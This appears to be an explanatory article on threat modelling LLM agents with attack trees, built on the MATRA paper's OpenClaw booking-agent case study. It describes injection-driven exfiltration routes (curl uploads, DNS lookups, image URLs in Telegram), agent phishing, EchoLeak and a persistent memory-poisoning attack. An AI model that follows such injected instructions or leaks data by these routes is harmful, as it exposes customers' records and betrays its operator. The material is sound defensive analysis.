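# Attack trees for threat modelling LLM agents, and how attack vectors are matched to scenarios

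## What an attack tree is and how an LLM agent can be attacked

Threat modelling means working out how a system could be harmed and what its owners should do about it, ideally before anything has happened. An attack tree is one of the older diagrams used for this. The root, at the top, is the harm. Below it the analyst writes the ways the harm could happen, then the steps each way requires, and so on down to actions concrete enough to judge one by one. Security engineers have drawn attack trees since the 1990s for safes, email encryption, voting systems and industrial control systems.

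Large language model (LLM) agents are a newer subject for attack trees. An LLM agent is a language model that plans and acts through tools such as a shell, a browser, an email account or a database, so its output has effects outside the conversation. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers et al., 2026), a paper accepted at the DeMeSSAI workshop on security in systems with AI, adapts attack trees to these agents. Its method has four stages: analysing the system, assessing how badly each possible harm would affect the business, building the attack trees, and quantifying the risk.

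### One turn of an agent

Suppose a developer runs an online booking service and has an agent answer the support mail, which is roughly the situation in MATRA's case study of the open-source agent OpenClaw. A customer writes to ask whether a booking for Friday went through. An email plugin fetches the message, and the agent's software adds the text to the model's input, next to the developer's standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model generates a request to query the bookings database. The software runs the query, using a password the developer stored, and adds the resulting rows to the model's input. The model then generates a request to send an email confirming the booking, and the software sends it. The model only produces text, and the ordinary software around it accesses the database and mail server by turning some of that text into actions.

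Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and follows as instructions, against the intentions of the people who deployed it. Cisco distinguishes direct from indirect injection by the route the text takes. In direct injection, the adversary's own input goes to the model. In the booking example, a stranger might get into the chat channel the developer uses to give orders and type one there. In indirect injection, the text arrives through a third-party channel, inside content that the agent handles as part of its work. The most obvious place is the customer's email, whose body or attachment can contain instructions, perhaps invisible to a human reader, to look up other customers' records and email them to an outside address. Injected text can also come from the database, a little later in the turn, if customers can write free text into a field that the query returns.

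The distinction between direct and indirect injection is blurry. Van hamme and colleagues use a support email as their standard example of indirect injection. But because outsiders can write to email, they also count it among the channels that make direct injection a primary concern for OpenClaw.

By either route, the injected instruction can use every permission the agent holds. This is partly because of how the model works. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), points out that LLMs do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. The model receives the developer's orders, the customer's email and the database rows as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. The software around the model is the other part of the reason. When the model generates a query, the software runs it with the stored password, which the database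 accepts regardless of whose words prompted the query. A customer who could never log in to the database can therefore get a query run on it with the developer's rights.

*LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), a post on cryptographer Bruce Schneier's blog Schneier on Security, groups prompt injection with buffer overflows and SQL injection, older attacks in which a computer treats an attacker's data as commands. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the user's data to the database separately, but prompt injection may never have an equivalent remedy, according to the NCSC statements in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. The agency therefore prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a program with its own authority that an outsider can talk into misusing that authority.

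Van hamme and colleagues keep the comparison with code injection, but use it to explain the consequences. Injected code runs with the host program's rights, and injected instructions run with the agent's. Both views lead to much the same practical advice. Defences can make an injection less likely to work but can't rule it out, so the designer should limit what an agent can do if an injection succeeds. These limits hold as long as they are enforced outside the model. For example, an injected email can't make the agent change a database if the agent's account has read-only access.

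### Naming the harm and mapping the system

To draw a tree, an analyst needs a harm to put at the root and a map of the system. Security engineers usually sort harms by three properties, called the CIA triad. Dover, in *FISMA*, quotes the definitions in US federal law. Confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure". Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and availability means timely and reliable access to it. The bookings database can lose any of these properties. The agent could mail customer records to a stranger, cancel bookings that customers have paid for, or run a query so heavy that the booking site stops responding. A wrongful cancellation can also happen without an attacker, if the model gets one condition in a database command wrong during routine work. MATRA covers such accidents as well as attacks.

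The map is usually a data flow diagram, which O'Reilly's *Modeling Systems* describes as the most common kind of system model in threat modelling. It shows a system's processes, data stores and outside parties, and the flows of data between them. For the booking agent, the outside parties include the customers, the developer and the company that hosts the model. The processes include the program that passes messages along and the program that runs the tools, and the database is a data store.

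On this map the analyst draws trust boundaries, which are lines that data and commands should not cross without a check. One boundary lies between the customers' mail and the agent, and both injected emails coming in and stolen records going out cross it. The model's input contains both the email and the developer's instructions with no boundary between them, so the checks have to go elsewhere on the map.

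### How an attack tree works

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the diagram using a physical safe as an example. The outline below shortens that example and splits the last branch into two steps.

```
Open the safe (OR)
    Pick the lock
    Learn the combination (OR)
        Find it written down
        Bribe the owner
        Eavesdrop on the owner (AND)
            Listen in on a conversation
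            Get the owner to say the combination
    Cut the safe open
    Exploit a bad installation (SAND)
        1. Install the safe improperly
        2. Come back later and open it
```

An OR node succeeds when any one of its children succeeds. For example, a burglar can open a safe by cutting it open or by learning the combination. An AND node succeeds only when all its children do. To overhear the combination, the burglar must be listening and the owner must say it. A SAND node (sequential AND) requires all its children to succeed in a given order. The burglar must first sabotage the safe's installation and then return. Schneier's article has only OR and AND nodes, and other researchers added SAND nodes.

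The entries with nothing beneath them are the leaves, and the analyst judges only those. In the simplest version, the analyst marks each leaf as possible or impossible and works upwards. An OR node is possible if any of its children is possible, and an AND node is possible only if all of them are. With Schneier's illustrative values, the only possible attacks on the safe are cutting it open and bribing the owner, so money spent on a better lock would be wasted. Schneier drew a similar lesson from a tree for the email encryption program PGP. An attacker could record the victim's keystrokes or tamper with the program on the victim's hard drive far more easily than break the encryption keys, though people worried about the keys' length.

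Each harm needs its own tree, though Schneier noted that trees may share branches. An agent's trees overlap considerably because the same email containing injected instructions could lead to a leak, a false cancellation or an outage.

The attack tree is older than Schneier's article. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013), a survey of more than 30 methods, traces it to the "threat logic trees" that Weiss introduced in 1991. Weiss's example showed how someone could obtain administrator privileges on a UNIX computer. It closely resembled the fault trees that safety engineers use to trace a breakdown to its causes.

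The survey credits the name "attack tree" to *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology* (1998), by Salter, Saydjari and colleagues, including Schneier. However, Schneier had already described attack trees under that name in a patent he filed in December 1996. Salter and colleagues describe each adversary by resources, access and tolerance for risk, compare that description with each vulnerability, and use countermeasures only against attacks that the adversary could and would want to mount. MATRA narrows its analysis similarly.

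For several years analysts drew these trees without an agreed mathematical meaning. In 2005 Mauw and Oostdijk, in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, supplied one. They treat a tree as a compact way of writing down a set of attacks, where each attack is a collection of leaves that the attacker must carry out together. An OR node stands for all the attacks of all its children, pooled. For an AND node, one takes an attack from each child and merges them, in every possible combination. By this rule the safe outline contains six attacks:

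- {pick the lock}
- {find the combination written down}
- {bribe the owner}
- {listen in, get the owner to say the combination}
- {cut the safe open}
- {install the safe improperly, come back and open it}

Two trees of different shapes have the same meaning if they produce the same set of attacks, so an analyst can rearrange a tree without changing its content. The number of attacks grows quickly when an AND node combines groups of options. If an agent has five places where an injection can enter and four channels through which data can leave, an AND node over the two groups represents twenty attacks. Mauw and Oostdijk deliberately left order out of their definition, so an AND node and a SAND node over the same leaves have the same meaning, though later theory restored the distinction.

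### Threat lists and attack graphs

Lists of threat categories are a more familiar aid than attack trees. The classic one is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created at Microsoft in 1999. The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. According to an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, STRIDE fits language models poorly because it assumes that software behaves the same way every time.

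The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, maintains newer lists for AI. A new edition of its Top 10 for LLM applications came out in August 2026, replacing the 2025 edition that Van hamme and colleagues cite. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the top three risks as prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means that an application has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires. The other seven are, in order, supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing resources), misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and careless handling of a model's output.

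A separate list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), covers agents. Its ten categories include goal hijacking, tool misuse, memory poisoning, insecure communication between agents, and rogue agents. The list gives real incidents for most categories. One is EchoLeak, an example of goal hijacking in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data.

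The rankings deserve some caution. For the new LLM list, OWASP (2026) checked its experts' views against thousands of real incidents, and the two did not always agree. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would have missed the top ten by raw incident counts. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful cases reach public databases. This is plausible but difficult to test with the same databases. A general ranking also does not measure how likely an attack is against a particular booking agent.

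The larger difference is that a tree shows how risks combine, while the LLM list presents them separately. For example, a leak of customer records through a support email involves at least three entries on the list: prompt injection lets the attacker in, excessive agency makes the attack worthwhile, and sensitive information disclosure is the result. In a tree, the disclosure is the root, and an AND node beneath it joins two requirements, redirecting the agent and moving the data out. An analyst can see from this that closing every way out would prevent the leak even if the injection still worked. A tree also describes one particular system, so the tree for a deployment with a single agent would leave out insecure communication between agents, even though that risk belongs on a general list.

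Analysts still need the lists when they build trees. Van hamme and colleagues consult OWASP's lists and several other catalogues for attack methods, then look for where each one could apply in the data flow diagram. They acknowledge that a tree can be no more complete than the catalogues and the analyst's knowledge.

An attack graph shows sequences of events, such as an intruder's progress from one computer on a network to the next, and its routes can cross and sometimes loop. Mauw and Oostdijk distinguish it from an attack tree by this focus on sequences, whereas a tree groups events under more abstract goals. Trees take less work to analyse. Kordy and colleagues note that for most methods the work grows in proportion to the number of nodes, although shared branches can increase it sharply, while in models that allow loops the number of possible states can explode. For one agent with a few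 tools and a few harms that its owner cares about, a tree is usually more manageable. It is weaker at showing how one attack prepares for another, as when an injected instruction is stored in an agent's long-term memory and takes effect in a later conversation.

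## Describing the deployment and choosing which harms to analyse

Before drawing a tree, an analyst has to decide what could be harmed, who or what could harm it, and how much that would matter. MATRA takes its procedure for this from SP 800-30, the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) last revised in 2012. The guide lets an assessment start from threats, from vulnerabilities, or from assets and impacts. Van hamme and colleagues start from assets and impacts, then trace backwards to the events that could cause those impacts. An analyst who starts from the bookings database asks how much harm losing it would do, and considers prompt injection as only one possible cause. An analyst who started from the agent's vulnerabilities would probably begin with prompt injection and could spend the whole assessment on it.

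The work runs in this order:

1. Collect the architecture documents, source code, configuration and any existing security documents.
2. Draw the data flow diagram from them.
3. List the assets that the diagram shows.
4. Select the threat sources, meaning whoever or whatever could cause harm, including accidents.
5. Ask the system's owner how badly each possible loss would hurt the business.
6. Turn the answers into impact scenarios. Each one names an asset, a security property and a concrete harm, and becomes the root of a tree.

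### The booking platform and its agent

The booking platform belongs to a developer who works alone and sells it to other businesses. OpenClaw runs on the developer's workstation. The developer gives it orders through the messaging app Telegram, for example to check the latest sign-ups, find out why a customer is getting errors, or deploy a fix to the test server. A community-built plugin connects OpenClaw to the support mailbox. OpenClaw uses Anthropic's Claude as its model, which it accesses with an API key stored on the workstation.

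The agent has five kinds of tool:

- `exec` runs shell commands, including the ones that query the database.
- `read`, `write` and `edit` work on files.
- `browser` operates a web browser.
- `message` sends messages through any connected channel.
- `memory_search` and `memory_get` look things up in long-term memory.

The agent's workspace folder contains the platform's source code, its deployment scripts, and a file with the production database password and the keys to outside services. The production database also serves the web application, the program that processes payments, and a reporting dashboard. It is the only authoritative record of customers, bookings, and invoices, so a bad query from the agent affects paying customers directly.

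The gateway, the program that passes messages between the channels, the model and the tools, is at the centre of the data flow diagram. OpenClaw can run some tools in a sandbox, which by default is a Docker container, an isolated environment with restricted access to the rest of the machine. The sandbox is off by default, and the case study's basic configuration leaves it off. Even when it is on, only the shell and file tools run inside it. Van hamme and colleagues place the browser and the `message` tool outside it, on the workstation. The analyst therefore has to draw the sandbox's boundary around only part of the agent, because a boundary around the whole agent would wrongly imply that the sandbox stops stolen records from leaving by email.

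The paper identifies seven assets from this diagram: the API credentials (A1), the messaging accounts (A2), the workspace files (A3), the conversation history and memory (A4), the agent application (A5), the production database (A6) and the platform's end users (A7). The end users are included because they trust messages from the developer, and an attacker who controlled the agent could use that trust to trick them into giving up their passwords.

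### Checking the description against current software

A description of OpenClaw goes out of date quickly, so an analyst should put a version number and a date on the diagram. According to OpenClaw, the project shipped 106 releases in 230 days before its largest update. The developers call that update OpenClaw 2.0, but its formal version number is 2026.8.1, as @IT's *OpenClawが事実上の「2.0」にアップデート、1.6万PRでAIエージェントを「使う」から「育てる」へ* explains.

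The sandbox was still off by default in July 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, and the gateway always stays outside it. The paper compares the sandbox on and off, but turning it on involves further decisions. One mode sandboxes every session except the agent's main one. By default, the container has no network connection, and the tools inside it use an isolated workspace instead of the real one. With those settings, the booking agent could neither edit the platform's source code nor reach the production database. Van hamme and colleagues assume that the database stays reachable, so the sandboxed version of their deployment needs an exception for that connection. The exception belongs on the diagram as a flow across the container's boundary.

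Where the browser runs also depends on configuration. OpenClaw already documented an optional browser container in early May 2026, around the time the paper appeared, so the paper's statement that the browser runs outside the sandbox is true only of deployments that don't use this option.

The rules about who may give the agent orders matter even more for the booking platform. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority to use them, and by default shell commands run on the host without the operator's approval. In May 2026 OpenClaw described its model as one trusted operator per gateway. The later version also allows a team whose members trust each other, but not users who distrust one another. Any customer can write to the support mailbox, which arguably puts the booking deployment outside both versions. OpenClaw also does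 not treat an attack as a vulnerability if it relies on prompt injection alone, without bypassing a policy, a login check or the sandbox. The developer therefore can't count on an OpenClaw patch to stop a leak through a support email.

Telegram may be better protected than Van hamme and colleagues assume. They count it, with email, as a channel that outsiders can reach. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, most chat channels by default reply to an unknown sender with a pairing code and do not process the message. If the developer's Telegram channel works this way, a stranger can't give the agent an order just by messaging it. Pairing would do little to protect the support mailbox, because the agent's job there is to read mail from strangers.

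Some later changes affect particular assets. Before version 2026.4.23, a manipulated model with access to OpenClaw's `gateway` tool could rewrite security settings, and the changes could survive a restart. The developers had blocked changes to a list of sensitive settings, but the list didn't cover some newer ones. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) describes how they replaced it with a short list of settings that the agent may change. This closes one route to weakening the agent application (A5), but an agent with an unsandboxed shell may still be able to edit the configuration file directly.

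OpenClaw 2.0 also moved session records and transcripts, part of A4, into an SQLite database. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026) reports that the browser profile now holds an unencrypted snapshot of part of a transcript, so the analyst has another location to mark. The release also introduced shared cloud sessions, and OpenClaw's developers warn that the access controls on these sessions are not a security boundary. @IT reports that an operator can now restrict a session's file access to the workspace and limit which hosts may receive a protected secret. An analyst should count these controls only if the developer has switched them on.

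### Which threat sources to keep

MATRA adapts its catalogue of threat sources from NIST. The adversarial ones are individuals (outsiders, insiders and privileged insiders), groups, organisations (competitors, suppliers, partners and customers) and nation states. The non-adversarial ones are accidents, such as a user's mistake or a failure in an automated process. MATRA leaves out NIST's categories for equipment failure and natural disasters.

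A source stays in the analysis only if it has a credible motive and a viable access path, meaning some route on the data flow diagram by which it could reach the system. Accidents have no motive, and Van hamme and colleagues recommend always including them when an agent can use tools autonomously. They keep four sources for the booking platform:

- A malicious customer, with low technical capability, can write to the support mailbox. The paper considers this the most realistic attacker, because the route is open to any customer and the motive is clear.
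- A competitor, with moderate capability, might want the customer database or the source code, and can use email or a doctored web page.
- An opportunistic outsider, with low to moderate capability, can leave instructions on web pages that the agent might read while browsing.
- An accident, such as a wrong database command, needs no attacker. The software executes the model's commands without asking anyone.

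The motive test should be read loosely enough to include the opportunistic outsider. Someone who plants instructions on a public web page may never have heard of the booking platform, and targets whichever agent happens to visit. An analyst who asks only who would want to harm this particular business would miss that person.

Van hamme and colleagues apply the same two tests to each pairing of a source with a scenario. For instance, they analyse the theft of customer records as an attack by the malicious customer, and the corruption of bookings as an accident. Because the tests already cover motive and access, capability is the only attacker attribute left to score.

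The paper does not explain why it rejected the other sources. Some reasons are easy to guess. A developer who works alone has no employees to turn against the business, and a nation state has little reason to attack a small booking platform. Leaving out suppliers is harder to justify, because the email plugin comes from the community and whoever maintains it can change code that handles every support message. Fortune (2026) reports that much of OpenClaw's risk comes from "skills", which are essentially apps or plugins. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists someone who tampers with plugins or model files among its standard attackers. The email plugin gives such an attacker an obvious route into the booking deployment, and the production passwords in the workspace are a plausible motive.

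OpenClaw 2.0 lets users inspect a plugin's source, version and capabilities before installing it. That might make a supplier attack less likely, which would affect the supplier's score but would not justify leaving the supplier out of the analysis.

### Rating the impact

For each asset, the analyst now asks the owner how the business would be affected if this source compromised the asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability, taking each property separately. The owner answers on a three-grade scale. Low means limited disruption or loss and a straightforward recovery. Moderate means noticeable losses and a recovery that takes effort and extra resources. High means major disruption, or heavy financial or reputational damage, with a recovery that is prolonged or perhaps impossible.

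Rating seven assets on three properties separately for each of four sources (three attackers and accidents) would take 84 ratings. Van hamme and colleagues reduce that number by assuming that a given loss costs the business the same whoever the attacker is, so they use one rating for all three attackers and another for accidents. For availability, a single rating covers both attacks and accidents. In the table below, the first rating in a pair is for attacks and the second is for accidents. A dash marks a combination that the paper treats as not applicable.

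| Asset | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 API credentials | High / Low | – | – |
| A2 Messaging accounts | – | High / Moderate | – |
| A3 Workspace files | High / – | High / Moderate | – |
| A4 Conversation history and memory | – | Moderate / Moderate | – |
| A5 Agent application | – | High / Moderate | Moderate |
| A6 Production database | High / – | High / Moderate | High |
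| A7 End users | High / – | High / – | – |

Twelve of the 21 cells have at least one rating. A few of the dashes are hard to accept. The paper marks the confidentiality of the conversation history as not applicable, although the history of an agent that answers support mail is likely to contain customers' messages and rows from the database. It also gives no accidental rating for a leak of customer records, but the agent could easily send one customer's booking to another by mistake. This gap is surprising in a paper that argues analysts should assess accidents as rigorously as attacks. Other dashes may be justified. For instance, losing access to the workspace might do little harm if the developer keeps a copy of the source code elsewhere.

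Confidentiality, integrity and availability also don't cover every kind of harm. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add safety, privacy, fairness, accountability and agency control (keeping the model within the user's intent and its own permissions). For the booking platform, a lack of accountability might mean the developer can't reconstruct why the agent cancelled a booking. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their assessment leaves out privacy-specific threats, and point to a separate method, LINDDUN, for those threats.

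### The nine scenarios

From the rated cells the paper derives nine impact scenarios:

| Scenario | Asset and property | Harm | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IS1 | A1, confidentiality | Someone steals the API keys | High |
| IS2 | A2, integrity | The agent sends unauthorised messages to customers or contacts | High |
| IS3 | A3, confidentiality | Source code or secrets leak | High |
| IS4 | A4, integrity | False or malicious entries get into long-term memory | Moderate |
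| IS5 | A6, availability | Heavy queries disrupt bookings and payments | High |
| IS6 | A6, confidentiality | Customers' personal data and booking records leak | High |
| IS7 | A5, integrity | A configuration change weakens security controls | High |
| IS8 | A6, integrity | Booking or invoice records become corrupt | High |
| IS9 | A7, confidentiality and integrity | The agent's messages trick customers into revealing passwords | High |

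Each scenario takes the highest rating given to any threat source. This rule is cautious, but it obscures the matrix's distinction between attacks and accidents. The owner rated accidental corruption of the database Moderate and deliberate corruption High, so IS8 is rated High. The paper uses that rating even when it analyses IS8 purely as an accident, which inflates the accident's risk score. An analyst could avoid this by using the relevant source's rating in each tree.

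The scenarios also overlap, which matters when someone later adds up the risks. For example, a phishing message (IS9) is one kind of unauthorised message (IS2).

### The missing scenario

The nine scenarios cover ten of the twelve rated cells, because IS9 covers two and the others cover one each. The two cells left out are the availability of the agent application, rated Moderate, and the integrity of the workspace files, rated High for attackers and Moderate for accidents. The paper gives no reason for leaving out either one.

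The first omission is probably harmless, because the developer can answer the mail by hand for a while if the agent stops working. That scenario's Moderate rating doesn't explain why it was left out, though, since the memory scenario (IS4) has the same rating and stayed in.

The workspace omission is more serious. Under MATRA, scenarios must be distinct and possible given the architecture, and tampering with the workspace appears to meet both conditions. The agent has tools for writing and editing files, and Van hamme and colleagues list modified files among the harms that such broad write access makes possible. No other scenario describes the same harm. IS3 covers someone reading the same files, and IS7 covers OpenClaw's settings, not the booking platform's code.

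An injected instruction could cause the agent to alter a deployment script. If the developer deploys the next fix without noticing, the altered script runs with whatever access the deployment process has. Sandboxing the agent would not necessarily prevent this, because the damage happens later, outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives a similar example, in which a coding agent tampers with an installed package and the user's editor later runs it outside the sandbox.

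Without a tree for workspace tampering, an analyst may also miss the controls that would address it. The paper's worked examples lead to limits on outgoing messages and database access, while a tree for workspace tampering would lead to a check of every code change before deployment. That check would not help with the scenarios in the worked examples.

An analyst can catch omissions like these by writing down a reason for every exclusion, whether of a threat source, a cell in the matrix or a scenario. Each reason should be specific enough that someone else could check it, and should come with a condition for looking at it again. For the booking platform, the record might begin like this:

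| Left out | Reason | Look again if |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | The developer works alone | The developer hires someone or shares a session |
| Nation states | No credible motive to attack this business | The platform gains a politically sensitive customer |
| Availability of the agent | The developer can answer support mail by hand | Customers come to depend on immediate replies |
| Suppliers | None found, so add the source | – |
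| Accidental leak of customer records | None found, so rate the cell | – |
| Integrity of the workspace | None found, so add a scenario | – |

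## Building the tree from harm to attack vector

Each impact scenario is the root of a tree with four levels. The scenario branches into objectives, and the attacker must achieve all of them for the harm to occur. Each objective branches into techniques, which are general methods of achieving it. Each technique branches into attack vectors, each of which applies the technique at one particular place in the system. For example, moving data out is an objective, exfiltration through a tool is a technique, and sending the records with the agent's email tool is a vector.

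An analyst using MATRA works down the tree in three stages:

1. From scenario to objectives. The analyst looks at the security property in the scenario and at whether the threat source is an attacker or an accident.
2. From objectives to techniques. The analyst searches threat catalogues for methods that could achieve each objective.
3. From techniques to vectors. The analyst goes through the data flow diagram to find where each technique could apply, and notes the controls already in place there.

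The third stage requires the most knowledge of the deployment. An analyst can learn from a catalogue that agents leak data through chat messages, but has to know this particular system to add that the developer reads the agent's replies in Telegram. *A Manual for Attack Trees* (Sonderen, 2019) notes that designing a tree takes detailed knowledge of both attack trees and the system.

### Two objectives that must both succeed

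In the OpenClaw case study, every scenario has two objectives under an AND node. When there is an attacker, one of them is always manipulation of the model, meaning that the attacker redirects the agent's actions. The case study gives two techniques for this, direct and indirect prompt injection. The other objective depends on the security property:

| Property | Other objective | Techniques | Scenarios |
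|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Move data out | Tool-based exfiltration, rendered-markup exfiltration | IS1, IS3, IS6 |
| Integrity | Carry out an unauthorised action | Tool-based action execution | IS2, IS4, IS7, IS8 |
| Availability | Use excessive resources | Expensive query execution | IS5 |

The attack needs both objectives, so a defender can stop it at either one. A successful injection leaks nothing if the records never leave the developer's systems, and the agent's ability to send email is harmless until a person or an error misdirects it.

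*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a reason for varying the second objective. It divides an attack into components, including a "return channel" through which results reach the attacker. Attacks that destroy data need no return channel. Blocking every route out of the booking system would help against leaks but would not stop an injected instruction from cancelling bookings.

The integrity objective is broad for OpenClaw. If an agent can only read, an attacker can do little to integrity beyond falsifying the text the user gets back. The booking agent's tools also let an attacker alter files, outgoing messages, database records and long-term memory.

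IS9, in which the agent's messages trick customers into revealing passwords, fits the pattern less well. The paper classifies it under both confidentiality and integrity, but the agent only sends a message, and the customers reveal the passwords themselves. An analyst could build IS9 as an integrity tree and add a third objective, that a customer believes the message. The tree could then include controls such as warning customers never to send passwords by email.

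For accidents, Van hamme and colleagues replace manipulation with unexpected model behaviour, and the technique beneath it is hallucination. In their example for IS8, the developer makes an ordinary request to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The model generates a valid database command but omits the payment condition, so the command cancels paid bookings of that age too. Customers receive false cancellation notices, and the payment program tries to refund completed transactions. Both objectives were again necessary, because the database would have rejected a malformed command and a command that only read data would have changed nothing. Because OpenClaw runs commands without asking anyone, the main uncertainty is how often the model makes such a mistake.

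The same substitution produces a tree for the accidental leak that the paper's impact matrix does not rate. This leak happens when the model puts one customer's booking in a reply to another customer and the email tool sends it.

The pattern covers only attacks that go through the model. OpenClaw's threat model describes a malicious skill whose code reads passwords from environment variables and configuration files without needing to manipulate the model. OpenClaw rates the remaining risk as critical because skills run with the agent's privileges. The maintainer of the booking platform's email plugin may be in a similar position. For a supplier, the root should be an OR node with two branches, one for attacks through the model and one for malicious code that acts directly.

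### Finding techniques in catalogues

Besides OWASP's lists, the second-stage catalogues include ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. MITRE (2026) used it to analyse several OpenClaw incidents and demonstrations. In one, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer put an indirect injection in a web page. The injection misused OpenClaw's control tokens, and the model called a tool that could run any command. The resulting script planted instructions in the agent's future system prompts, which let the attacker issue further commands from a remote server.

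An analyst would split this attack into parts before using it. The web page belongs under manipulation of the model, and the command belongs under unauthorised action. The planted instructions are themselves a harm, close to IS4, and they also give the attacker a way to manipulate the model later.

Catalogues take time to absorb new research, so recent experiments are also worth checking. The Hacker News (2026) describes tests in which Varonis Threat Labs connected an OpenClaw agent to a Gmail inbox full of realistic business mail and mock secrets. The researchers distinguish prompt injection, which hides instructions in data, from "agent phishing", a believable request that arrives through a normal channel. Agent phishing works because the agent acts before checking who sent the request. The agent failed both tests that involved exfiltration, including one in which the sender posed as a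 team lead from an outside address.

An analyst should add agent phishing for the booking agent, since the case study's techniques don't include it. A stranger could email the support mailbox, claiming to be the new accountant of a business that uses the platform, and ask for last month's bookings. A filter for hidden instructions would not catch this email, but a rule that only verified addresses may request records would stop it.

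### The tree for leaked customer records

The outline below is a tree for IS6. It uses the case study's objectives and techniques, adds agent phishing, and combines vectors from the paper with others that the booking deployment may allow.

```
IS6: Customer records leak from the production database (AND)
    Objective: Manipulate the model (OR)
        Technique: Direct prompt injection
            Vector: order typed into the Telegram channel
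        Technique: Indirect prompt injection (OR)
            Vector: instructions in a support email
            Vector: instructions on a web page
            Vector: instructions in a workspace file
            Vector: instructions in a booking record
        Technique: Agent phishing
            Vector: believable request in a support email
    Objective: Move the records out (OR)
        Technique: Tool-based exfiltration (OR)
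            Vector: exec, upload with curl
            Vector: exec, DNS lookup containing the data
            Vector: browser, visit to a URL containing the data
            Vector: message, reply to the customer's email
            Vector: message, email to a new address
        Technique: Rendered-markup exfiltration (OR)
            Vector: Telegram, image with the data in its URL
            Vector: Telegram, link with the data in its URL
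```

Suppose the attacker is a customer whose support email has already caused the agent to look up other customers' records. The attacker still needs a way to receive those records.

The agent could use the shell to send the records to the attacker in two ways. It could upload them to the attacker's server with curl, a common command-line program for transferring data. It could also use a DNS lookup, which finds the numerical address of a website, by putting the data in the name being looked up. According to *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, this DNS method gets past many controls that block ordinary web traffic, so it needs its own entry in the tree. The agent could also use the browser, because visiting a URL sends any text in the URL to the server.

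The agent's reply may be the simplest way to get the data out, because the attacker is a customer waiting for an answer from support and the agent's job is to send one. This is why the outline separates a reply from an email to a new address. OpenClaw's threat model recommends explicit confirmation of new recipients for outgoing messages. That control would interrupt an email to an unfamiliar address, but probably not a reply to the person who had just written in.

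In rendered-markup exfiltration, the injected instructions have the agent include an image in its next Telegram message to the developer. The image's URL points to the attacker's server and contains encoded customer records. Telegram fetches the image automatically, and the attacker reads the records from the server's log. A link works the same way but needs the developer to click it, unless the chat service fetches links to make previews, as many do. The analyst should therefore test whether a link needs a click in this deployment.

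EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot, worked in much the same way. In his slides *Every Component Passed Review*, the security architect Christian Schneider describes how the attack begins with an email that contains invisible text and that nobody has to open. Days later the user asks Copilot to summarise recent emails, and the response includes an image whose URL carries private data. According to *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, the attack avoided two defences. Copilot's link filter missed the image because it was written in a less common way, and the URL pointed to an approved Microsoft Teams service, which passed the request on to the attacker. A list of approved websites might therefore not remove the image vector from the booking agent's tree.

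The support email appears under both injection and phishing because the two techniques call for different controls. It does not appear under direct injection, although Van hamme and colleagues also discuss email as a route for that. Listing the same email and instructions under both kinds of injection would count one vector twice.

The outline has six ways to manipulate the model and seven ways to move the records out. Under Mauw and Oostdijk's rule, these combine into 42 attacks, but the analyst only has to judge the 13 vectors. Before scoring them, the analyst removes any that this attacker can't use or this configuration doesn't permit.

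### Starting from the entry points

An analyst can also start with what an attacker can reach and ask what could happen next. Christian Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, proposes such a method. (Schneider is a different person from Bruce Schneier, whose tree for a safe appears earlier.) The method divides an agent system into five zones, and the slides assign each zone a level of trust. The middle column below applies the zones to the booking agent:

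| Zone | In the booking agent | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Input surfaces | Emails, Telegram messages, web pages | Not at all |
| 2. Planning and reasoning | The model's choice of next step | Not for instructions found in its input |
| 3. Tool execution | Database queries, shell commands, outgoing email | Only as far as the current task requires |
| 4. Memory and state | Conversation history, long-term memory | Uncertain, because earlier sessions wrote it |
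| 5. Communication between agents | None, because there is one agent | As little as the other agent's worst input |

The analyst maps the architecture onto the zones, lists the entry points in each, and traces realistic attacks from zone to zone. At every step, the analyst asks what could go wrong, which controls would prevent it, and what would happen if those controls failed. The analyst builds attack trees only for the riskiest attack chains, then labels each node with a risk from OWASP's list for agents and looks up matching requirements in AIUC-1, an audited security standard for AI agents. In the last two steps, the analyst tests the chosen controls with what-if questions and checks the whole system for anything missed.

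Tracing the support email through the zones could reveal an attack that the IS6 tree shows poorly. The email enters through zone 1 and influences the model in zone 2. The model saves a note in long-term memory (zone 4) instead of requesting customer records immediately. According to the note, booking reports should always go to an extra address. A week later the developer asks for a report, the model reads the note, and the email tool sends a copy to the attacker. MATRA would split this attack between two trees, one for the false memory (IS4) and one for the leak (IS6). An analyst looking at only one tree could miss the connection, and might also underrate IS4, whose impact is only Moderate. HiddenLayer's demonstration shows that such a delay is realistic for OpenClaw.

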